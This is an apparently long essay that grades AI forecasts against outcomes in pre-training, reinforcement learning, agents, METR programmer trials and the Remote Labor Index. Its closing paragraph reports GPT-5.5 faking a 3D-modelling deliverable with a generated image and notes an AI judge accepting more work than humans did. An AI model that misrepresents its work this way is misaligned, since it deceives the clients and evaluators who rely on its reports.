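The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of its usefulness. When AI was probably writing most of Anthropic's code, employees reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that AI would write 90% of code but still be wrong about how much it would affect research.

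The website AI Forecast Ledger also marks the 90% prediction as a miss. By September 2026, its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions. Only one had come true, the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. But the site collects what it calls the "loudest" predictions, which partly explains the low success rate. Its grades are also unsigned.

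Anthropic's larger prediction is still unresolved. In March 2025 the company told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields. In Amodei's fuller description, the AI can also work alone on tasks lasting weeks, and a company can run millions of copies of it at 10 to 100 times human speed.

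Because parts of this definition are vague, Redwood Research proposed a test. The prediction fails if, at the start of July 2027, AI clearly cannot automate AI research, nor most of the scientific work that people do remotely, nor most remote office jobs. The post gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic never stated a probability, so the post assumed it meant about 50%. If so, a failure would be only modest evidence against the company's judgement.

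To find earlier signs of whether Anthropic's prediction would come true, the author compressed the remaining events of *AI 2027* into 60% of the time. The prediction therefore required AI to advance about 1.7 times as fast as the scenario (1/0.6) from late 2025, whereas the scenario's authors estimated in both of their gradings that actual progress was slower than the scenario. On the compressed schedule, research engineers would work almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would be able to do all of their work by December.

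Estimates of uplift disagree on whether AI has kept to that schedule. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 put their coding uplift at 4 on average, ahead of the June figure. Kokotajlo's estimate in August was 2, well behind that figure, and he thought the employees were probably exaggerating.

The sceptical forecast was also too slow in one respect. Its author mainly argued that existing trends pointed to a later date, and the METR trend suggested a time horizon of about three hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. AI reached that in April, eight months early.

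## Pre-training and reinforcement learning: expectations and outcomes

Fast progress in one layer can make up for slow progress in another, so a scenario's overall grade cannot show whether each layer was harder than its enthusiasts expected. The two layers that train the model, pre-training and reinforcement learning, have very different histories. In late 2024 many people thought pre-training would bring little further improvement, but in 2026 it improved much faster than in the previous three years. Reinforcement learning produced large gains almost at once, and people disagree about how long those gains can last and how far they extend beyond mathematics and programming.

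### The formula behind the early optimism

The main number engineers track during pre-training is the loss, also called log-perplexity, which measures how well the model predicts text it has never seen. To calculate it, they take the probability the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, and average the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A probability of 50% contributes 0.69 and a probability of 5% contributes 3.0, so better predictions mean a lower loss.

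Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that the loss followed a simple formula:

L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

L is the loss and C is the computation used in the training run, in petaflop-days. A petaflop-day is the computation done in one day at a quadrillion operations per second.

| Computation (petaflop-days) | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
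|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.66 | 7.0% |
| 10 | 2.37 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 2.11 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1.88 | 15.2% |

Each tenfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%, because 10^−0.05 is 0.89. Halving the loss takes about a million times as much computation (2 to the 20th power). So the formula implied that models would keep improving, but only if companies kept multiplying their spending. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend weakening, though they noted it must flatten out eventually. The bottom two rows of the table extrapolate beyond their runs.

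The formula predicts loss, but forecasters care about abilities. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Optimists relied on experience instead. Each of OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before and could do things its predecessor could not, so optimists expected the next hundredfold increase to bring new abilities too.

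### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. In May 2024 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, compared the computers behind GPT-3 and GPT-4 to a shark and an orca, and said the next one was the size of a whale. He said the returns from scale were nowhere near diminishing. A month later Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 AI would make another leap as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

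In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had been one of the strongest believers in scale, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. In a talk that December, he said one reason was that computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded to the reports by writing that "there is no wall".

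OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Karpathy wrote that it used about ten times as much pre-training computation as GPT-4 and was a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. It cost developers 30 times as much per word of input as GPT-4o, the company's standard model. OpenAI withdrew it from its developer service that July.

The loss figures make GPT-4.5 look less like a failure. Anthropic later compared several OpenAI models. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of that comparison, gives a loss of about 0.904 for GPT-4o and 0.876 for GPT-4.5, a fall of 3%. The 2020 formula would predict a fall of 11% for ten times the computation, to about 0.81.

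But the formula came from small models predicting web pages, and OpenAI measured these losses on computer code. Some of the loss on any text is also unavoidable, because nobody could guess every variable name a programmer will choose. If the unavoidable part is 0.6, an 11% cut in the other 0.304 would bring the loss to 0.871, very close to GPT-4.5's result. The actual unavoidable part is unknown, so these two numbers can't show that the scaling law failed. They are equally consistent with the law holding while customers noticed too little improvement for the price.

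OpenAI's later models didn't build on GPT-4.5's advantage for some time. According to Mowshowitz, the loss of the company's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.5 was only about level with GPT-4.5, which was more than a year older. Scott's "whale" model also arrived late and was too expensive to keep in service. "Harder than expected" is therefore a fair description of pre-training at OpenAI from 2023 to 2025.

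### The fall in loss during 2026

OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published these figures from the company's own record as a first step towards companies agreeing on limits to the loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, so the best way to track AI's progress is to track the loss.

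*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5. From 2022 until early 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After the trend broke in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, a gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 takes about nine weeks.

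The scaling law does not predict an acceleration. If companies multiply their computation by the same factor every year, the law predicts that the loss will fall by the same percentage each year, so each fall will be smaller than the last in absolute terms. An acceleration requires either a sudden jump in computation or much better methods.

gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*, on LessWrong. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied the accumulated improvements, and then quickly used computing power it already had. If so, the line is steep because OpenAI was clearing a backlog, and it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

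Spreading the gains over the stalled period gives a rough idea of how much of the bend a backlog could explain. Nine months at 0.156 a year lowers the loss by 0.117. If the loss fell by 0.022 in each of the two years before that, the average over all two and three quarter years is about 0.06 a year. That is less than three times the earlier rate, rather than seven times, and the earlier rate was itself low because of the stall. So a backlog could account for most of the bend, though the average would still be well above what anyone looking at OpenAI's models in 2025 would have extrapolated.

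Part of the bend might also come from the measurement. OpenAI admits that its test set is small, and it changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can affect the loss. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, pointed out that companies now train more heavily on code, so a test on code could exaggerate the general improvement. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested this objection on 19 reasoning models that anyone can download. He measured the loss of the pre-trained models behind them on web text, code and a mixture of other material. The three measures correlated strongly, and his results barely changed whichever he used. This makes Ord's objection less likely to matter, although OpenAI's training data may differ from that of the open models.

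At some companies, larger training runs are probably not the main reason for recent gains. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. That threshold is about five times a common estimate for GPT-4, while the leading company in *AI 2027* trains a model with 200 times as much computation as GPT-4. A few Claude models may have had much larger training runs, and the count includes smaller, cheaper models. But people who expected better models to come mainly from enormous runs were wrong about how models would improve.

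Better training data may explain more of the progress than better training recipes. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, took the best public training recipe and the best public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, and trained small models on combinations of them. By 2025, better data had cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 in six years, or about 1.9 a year. Aschenbrenner had expected 3.2 a year from better methods. However, the experiments used only public methods and at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, so the rate inside the leading companies could easily be higher.

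Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, thinks pre-training never stopped working and only became boring while attention moved to reinforcement learning. OpenAI's record only partly supports this, since three years with little change in loss looks a lot like a plateau from outside. The record does show that the plateau was temporary. Pre-training fell short of what the optimists of 2024 expected for the next two years, but its progress in the third year proved wrong the people who had concluded that the method was exhausted.

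### How reasoning models learn

OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, while the bad news about pre-training was accumulating. A reasoning model starts as an ordinary pre-trained model. Training software then gives it problems whose answers a computer can check, such as competition maths problems, and has it write many attempts at each one, every attempt containing thousands of words of working. The software then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and the steps in failed ones less likely.

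Suppose the model makes 16 attempts at a problem and gets four right. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. The software strengthens each right attempt by 0.75, its distance above the average, and weakens each wrong attempt by 0.25. Over many problems, the model learns to check its work and to start again after a mistake, because attempts that do so succeed more often.

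If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. The pre-trained model therefore has to be good enough to succeed occasionally, which is one reason reinforcement learning did so little for language models before pre-training had made them capable. Reinforcement learning also provides little feedback. Pre-training corrects the model at every token, but in reinforcement learning an attempt 10,000 tokens long gets a single score, and training on a correct answer reinforces even the mistaken steps in the attempt. Karpathy called this "sucking supervision through a straw" in his October 2025 interview.

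The finished model uses inference-time compute because training rewarded it for reasoning at length. Users can usually get a better answer by letting it think longer or make several attempts.

Optimists had high hopes for reinforcement learning. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei wrote that every company was still spending so little on it that raising the budget from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains. He expected companies to increase spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars. He also called this moment a "crossover point", which implies that the easy gains would not last.

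### Ord's estimate and what happened next

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Ord tried to work out what would happen after the easy gains by comparing two charts that OpenAI had published with o1. Both showed o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition, one as reinforcement learning increased and the other as thinking time increased. On logarithmic scales, accuracy rose about half as steeply with reinforcement learning as with thinking time. An improvement that took 100 times as much thinking time would therefore take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

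Earlier research suggested that using 1,000 times the inference compute improves a model about as much as using 100 times the pre-training compute, the usual step from one GPT generation to the next. He reasoned that because reinforcement learning needs twice as many factors of ten as inference for the same gain, a step of that size would take about 1,000,000 times the reinforcement learning compute.

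Companies could manage the first part of such an increase because they started from so little. If reinforcement learning takes 0.1% as much computation as pre-training, a company can increase it 1,000-fold before the two are equal. Ord estimates that this increase improves a model by half a GPT generation. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power. If computing power quadruples every year, the next 1,000-fold increase takes five years.

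Others reached similar conclusions from other evidence. *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong comment, argues that the faster growth in METR's time horizons may come from reinforcement learning catching up with pre-training in scale, a gap that xAI's Grok 4 had almost closed by mid-2025. If so, the speedup happens only once and moves the older trend forward by less than a year. *METR Time Horizons*, from early 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, although it reported that recent time horizons were doubling about every three and a half months.

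The main reply to Ord is that progress did not slow when his argument suggested it might. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well several curves fit four measures of ability. On three of them, the best fit used separate lines for ordinary and reasoning models, with a one-off jump between the two and a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. A one-time boost would explain the jump, but it would explain the steeper slope only while reinforcement learning was still catching up.

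OpenAI's 2025 models are a fairly clean test of progress without much better pre-training, because their pre-training loss barely changed. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI puts o3 at 147.1 in April and GPT-5.2 Pro at 155.1 in December, a rate of about 12 points a year. Ivanov quotes Epoch AI's trend for the best models as 16.6 points a year, so progress may have slowed somewhat, but it was far from stalling. Later models are not a clean test, because pre-training began improving again too.

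Ord's estimate could still be right about what it measured. He compared different amounts of computation using the same method, while Epoch AI measured progress per year, as companies improved their methods and spent more. His estimate also depends on two charts of one model's results on one mathematics test, where accuracy can't rise above 100% however much the model improves. The safest conclusion is that reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation for the improvement it produces, but that through 2025 companies still found ways to keep improving models with it. Most people who did the calculations had expected less, so it is hard to say that progress was harder than expected.

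Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML, is the main evidence against acceleration. It is a set of unusual machine learning tasks in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools. Progress on it followed a single straight line, though Epoch AI had only about a year of earlier results and could have missed a change. Epoch AI suggests that companies have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such conditions. The three measures on which progress did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

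### Patel's argument about generalisation

In a December 2025 essay, *Thoughts on AI progress*, Patel discussed the possibility that reinforcement learning improves only the skills it trains. AI companies were paying an industry of suppliers to build practice environments in which models learn specific skills, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. Patel saw this as a bad sign, because nobody would need to build in these skills one by one if models were about to learn on the job as people do. Unless models could soon learn that way, Patel argued, human-level AI was not close.

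Patel illustrated the problem with a biologist whose work includes looking at slides and deciding whether a dot is a certain kind of cell. An AI researcher replied that image recognition is easy to train. Patel thought this missed the point, since human workers are valuable partly because nobody has to build a special training programme for each small task in each laboratory. Jobs contain hundreds of such tasks, and many change from week to week.

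He also complained that optimists were using the reputation of the pre-training scaling law to support their claims about reinforcement learning. Pre-training had a clean public trend across many orders of magnitude, but reinforcement learning had no comparable trend, and the best attempt to piece one together, Ord's estimate, was discouraging.

One reply is that AI may only need to learn AI research, rather than every job, and could then help to invent a better way of learning. Much of AI research consists of coding and running experiments that a computer can score. *AI 2027* describes a similar scenario. Patel found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that human researchers have not solved in decades.

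Members of the AI Futures Project take the opposite view on this point. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think it plausible that further training alone would be enough to turn today's pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher, meaning an AI that a company would rather rely on than a team of the best human researchers working without AI. If they are right, Patel's observation about Excel could be correct and still have little effect on the date.

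The evidence since then suggests that Patel was right about how companies train models but overestimated how much this limits them. Companies still build practice environments, and results on WeirdML suggest that the benefits are uneven. But AI has proved previously unproved theorems, so in mathematics at least, training on problems with known answers produced an ability that went well beyond those problems. This is weaker evidence about the biologist's slides, because nothing like a proof checker exists for them. Patel changed his view in 2026.

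### When one layer slows and another takes over

Reinforcement learning began to produce gains just as large pre-training runs were disappointing people. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI dates the start of faster progress to early 2024, when people were saying that pre-training was stalling. oaoage reports that Anthropic's comparison of OpenAI's models shows how completely reinforcement learning replaced pre-training as the source of gains for a while. The comparison uses Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index.

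| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 gained 10 points over GPT-4o, mainly from better pre-training. At the same ratio of points to loss improvement, o3's tiny improvement in loss would have added less than one point, yet o3 gained 22. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models show a milder version of the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

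The table also helps explain why people were so disappointed in GPT-4.5. Its ten-point improvement would have been respectable a year earlier, but o1 was already out and scored higher, with a much smaller and cheaper pre-trained model. GPT-4.5's size also made it a poor candidate for reinforcement learning, since the model has to write out every practice attempt and each attempt costs more with a larger model.

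AI companies did not all shift from pre-training to reinforcement learning at once. The blogger nostalgebraist observes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, and asks whether reinforcement learning caused the same speedup at both companies at different times. If so, progress at the frontier looked smoother than progress at either company.

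Other methods can only partly replace pre-training, however. In Ivanov's sample of open models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, the capability score rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same pre-training loss, while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year. Work outside pre-training therefore accounts for about half of the progress (52%, with a range from 35% to 75%), and better pre-trained models account for the rest. A company that had to give up on pre-training might put more effort into the alternatives and get more from them. Kaplan (2026), who led the 2020 research and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, raises this concern in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He points out that a limit on loss would not capture gains from reinforcement learning, and Anthropic warns that such a limit could push companies towards reinforcement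 learning.

Overall progress can stay steady even when individual methods disappoint. Suppose a field has three promising methods, and each independently has a 50% chance of meeting its enthusiasts' hopes over the next two years. The chance that all three succeed is only 12.5%, so at least one will probably prove harder than expected. But the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%. If one success is enough to keep overall progress on trend, the trend is much more likely to continue than any particular method is to succeed. A common cause of failure, such as a shortage of chips, would make the trend less likely to continue.

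Whether the substitution counts against an optimist depends on what the forecast relied on. Someone who expected a much larger computer to produce much better models by 2025 was right about the models but wrong about the reason, and deserves only partial credit. The most detailed optimistic forecasts didn't depend on pre-training alone. Aschenbrenner expected large gains from letting models think for longer, in addition to those from computation and algorithms, and Kokotajlo predicted in 2021 that companies would use more computation when models answer. Both misjudged the sizes of the contributions, expecting more from ever-larger training runs than those runs delivered by 2025, but they had named the replacement.

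The optimists also had some luck with timing. Reinforcement learning could take over so quickly because companies had spent almost nothing on it, which left room for a thousandfold increase within a couple of years. A method can grow that much only once. Pre-training picked up again in 2026 partly by using computing power and research that had gone unused while it was out of favour. The next time a method slows down, companies will probably have less room to expand an alternative and less unused computing power and research to draw on. A forecast that counts on another substitution has to assume that they will find something else they have neglected.

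## Agents and scaffolding: expectations and outcomes

Forecasts about agents have missed more clearly than forecasts about training. Enthusiasts expected agents to run small businesses in 2023 and to join the workforce in 2025, but outside programming neither happened on time. Agents then improved quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of real freelance projects, rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 41.3% in November 2026.

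### The agent loop and compounding errors

An agent works in a loop. The scaffolding sends the model a goal, a list of tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model replies with an action, such as opening a web page or running a program. The scaffolding carries out the action, adds the result to the record and sends the record back to the model. This continues until the model submits its work or the budget runs out.

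METR measures time horizons with a minimal scaffold, ReAct, and a more complex one, Triframe. In Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before every action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The scaffold then carries out the highest-rated action (METR, 2026).

Long tasks are difficult because errors compound. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and a single error ruins the result, an agent will complete a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99 to the 100th power).

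| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | Almost never |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

An improvement in an agent's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show up on a test of single steps, but it raises the success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. Agents can therefore seem useless for years while their models steadily improve, and then become useful quite suddenly.

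The calculation assumes that the agent never corrects a mistake. If it makes an error at each step with probability e, and notices and repairs each error with probability r, its chance of completing n steps is (1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, an agent that repairs half its errors succeeds 61% of the time. One that repairs 90% of them succeeds 90% of the time, the same as an agent that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Repairs take extra steps, but with only about one error per 100 steps, they have little effect on these success rates.

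Some errors can't be undone, such as booking a non-refundable flight for the wrong day. An agent may also detect an error and not fix it. In one of METR's tests, Claude Opus 4.5 made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution wasn't very good, and submitted it anyway.

### AutoGPT and BabyAGI

Two free programs, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, appeared within weeks of GPT-4's release in March 2023. In April, Fortune (2023) reported that people could use BabyAGI to plan and carry out a campaign for more Twitter followers, or to create and run a content marketing business. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* called agents the next "killer app" after ChatGPT. Less than a month after its launch, AutoGPT had more than 100,000 stars (public bookmarks) on the code-sharing site GitHub. The investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote in *Agents on the Brain* that this was more than the programming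 language Go had, but that it was unclear how useful such programs were for real tasks.

BabyAGI used GPT-4 to turn a goal into a to-do list and then worked through the list. AutoGPT used a modified version of the ReAct loop. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* gives the example of planning a birthday party for a girl who likes unicorns. For this task, AutoGPT would prompt GPT-4 for the next action, then prompt it separately to assess whether that action was good or bad and why. AutoGPT could also save its history and write and run its own code.

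Early users found that AutoGPT cost too much and achieved too little. Analytics India Magazine quoted one disappointed user who said it "just wasted $10" of GPT-4 access. GPT-4 then cost 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input and could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time. If the agent's record of its work filled that space at every step, a 50-step task would cost about $12. If each step also had a 95% chance of success, the agent would finish only about 8% of such tasks, and each success would cost about $156.

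The main problem was probably GPT-4 itself, since AutoGPT's scaffolding already included a loop, tools, memory and a self-criticism step. GPT-4 generated both the actions and the criticism, and a model that chooses a bad action will often rate it as good when prompted to check it. Its context window also held only a few thousand words of the agent's history. Companies had not yet used much reinforcement learning to train models for long sequences of actions.

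The disappointed user thought AutoGPT would be amazing "in a year or so". Anthropic released Claude Code, its first agent that many programmers used for daily work, 22 months later. The pace ratio is about 0.55 if that release counts as success, or about 0.4 if success came only with the stronger models of November 2025. The prediction was one anonymous person's guess, but it was modest compared with the claims that agents could already run a business.

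### The "year of agents"

The forecasts for 2025 came from people who ran AI companies. In January Altman wrote that 2025 might bring the first agents to "join the workforce" and "materially change the output of companies". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's chief product officer, said ChatGPT would start doing real-world tasks such as filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms. Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce, spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars. Amodei told the *Financial Times* he thought AI would be able to do what a PhD student or an early-career professional can do.

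On 1 January, Gary Marcus made a competing forecast that companies would hype agents all year but that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". In *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025), written with five months of the year left, he judged that he had been right. All the big companies had introduced agents, but he knew of none that was reliable outside narrow uses. On a Carnegie Mellon benchmark of office work, agents failed 70% of the time on some tasks. In a test of bookkeeping with a year of real company data, their errors grew over time, which Marcus expected to be typical because each extra step is another chance to make a mistake.

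Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, reached a similar verdict around the start of 2026. His *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* describes OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Newport concluded that nobody knew how to build the promised digital employees. He also cited Karpathy's October remark about a decade of agents.

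By Newport's account, Weil's forecast failed because no widely used product could reliably book a hotel. Altman's is harder to grade because he wrote "may" and didn't say how much company output had to change. The best evidence for Altman's forecast is Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in February 2025, and the Codex agent, which OpenAI released that spring. Newport sets both aside as achievements of "previous years" that led people to wrongly expect agents for other kinds of work. But agents did join one workforce in 2025, and programming is too large an industry to be a "very narrow" exception.

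Marcus also told Newport that language models would never be able to deliver what the companies had promised. That claim now looks much too strong, because the agents that progressed so rapidly in 2026 are all built on language models.

### METR's trial of experienced programmers

Even in programming, agents and other AI tools helped less in early 2025 than people thought. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR between February and June with 16 programmers who worked on large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and help to improve. The programmers had contributed to their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code.

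Each programmer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

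| Estimate | Effect of AI on working time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists' forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| The programmers' own forecast | 24% less |
| The programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured effect | 19% more |

The programmers expected to work about 1.3 times as fast with AI (1/0.76) but worked 0.84 times as fast (1/1.19). Many hours of practice with the tools did not correct their impression. The measured effect is quite uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% more time, but even 2% more time is far from what anyone forecast.

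Screen recordings showed that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing instructions, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five: the programmers overestimated how useful AI would be, they already knew their code very well, the projects were large and complicated, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about each project. The slowdown was greater on tasks the programmers knew best. Becker and colleagues therefore warn against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI could easily have saved time.

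The trial is unusually good evidence that experts were too optimistic. They made their forecasts before they knew the result, and their average forecast was far too optimistic, so the error can't come from selecting only the most optimistic ones. But the trial tested how useful AI was at the time, and an expert could be wrong about that while correctly predicting how fast the models would improve.

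### The follow-up

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. METR (2026) reported results from more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers took 18% less time, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect, but the returning programmers' estimate is very different from the 19% slowdown in the first trial.

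METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low, because programmers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some declined to join the study. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks in case they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which gave programmers less reason to accept working without AI. Some programmers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

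Suppose AI cuts the time needed for 60 tasks by 5% and for another 40 tasks of the same length by 50%. It saves 23% overall. If the programmers hold back 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured saving will be only 11%.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) looked for tasks and programmers with larger speedups than the average. The estimated speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks for which the programmers had expected AI to help substantially, and 25% for the programmer who gained most. These speedups are still modest, though a reanalysis can't include tasks that nobody submitted.

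The refusals don't prove that AI had made programmers much faster. In the first trial, people felt faster but were slower, and some said working with AI took less effort. One participant in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. People might feel that way about a tool that saves effort but little time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that recent models probably speed programmers up materially. The change from slowdown to speedup is fairly convincing, but the second trial can't show how large the speedup is.

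### Coding agents in 2026

Other evidence suggests that programmers' use of agents grew very quickly. By February 2026, a year after its release, Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub. In the second quarter, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. The METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents at least doubled the staff's research output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

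Agents also took on larger jobs. AutoGPT's early users had struggled to get through a few dozen steps. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the company's engineers used its November models for software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible. Anthropic also says Fable 5.2 can work on loosely defined engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand other agents.

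### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on computer work other than programming. It uses 240 projects that people had completed for pay, mostly through the freelance marketplace Upwork, including animated advertisements, architectural plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it.

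The best agent in October 2025, Manus, succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Its successes were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' submissions, missing parts in 36% and corrupted or empty files in 18%. One common failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

| Results published | Best agent | Projects completed acceptably |
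|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| Before July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports it as 16.1%. The difference probably comes from incomplete grading. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that American export controls interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%, well above the next best model's 8.3%.

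The November score is from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which also gives 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.2 is therefore far ahead of the other leading models, and the rise would be smaller, to about 21%, if measured by the typical leading model.

Compounding errors could explain why scores rise so fast. If every project took 100 steps, a success rate of 2.5% would mean 3.6 uncorrected errors per 100 steps, and a rate of 41.3% would mean 0.9. Cutting uncorrected errors to about a quarter would then let an agent complete more than 16 times as many projects.

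This model is too simple. If errors at each step were the main obstacle, agents should fail more often on projects that take people longer, but the Center for AI Safety found that their success rate on the index stays flat or rises slightly with project length. Human working time is a poor guide to the number of steps an agent needs, and some short jobs, such as transcribing music, require a skill that agents lack. An agent that can't identify which notes are playing will fail at the first step, even if it corrects its other mistakes well.

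Another obstacle is that agents tend to overrate their own work. For the July results, the Center for AI Safety added a second agent that inspected each piece of work and sent it back for revision. This helped, but AI critics are still unreliable. When the Center tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI judge, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom it was supposed to have modelled in 3D, and a judge could discover this only by opening the 3D model.

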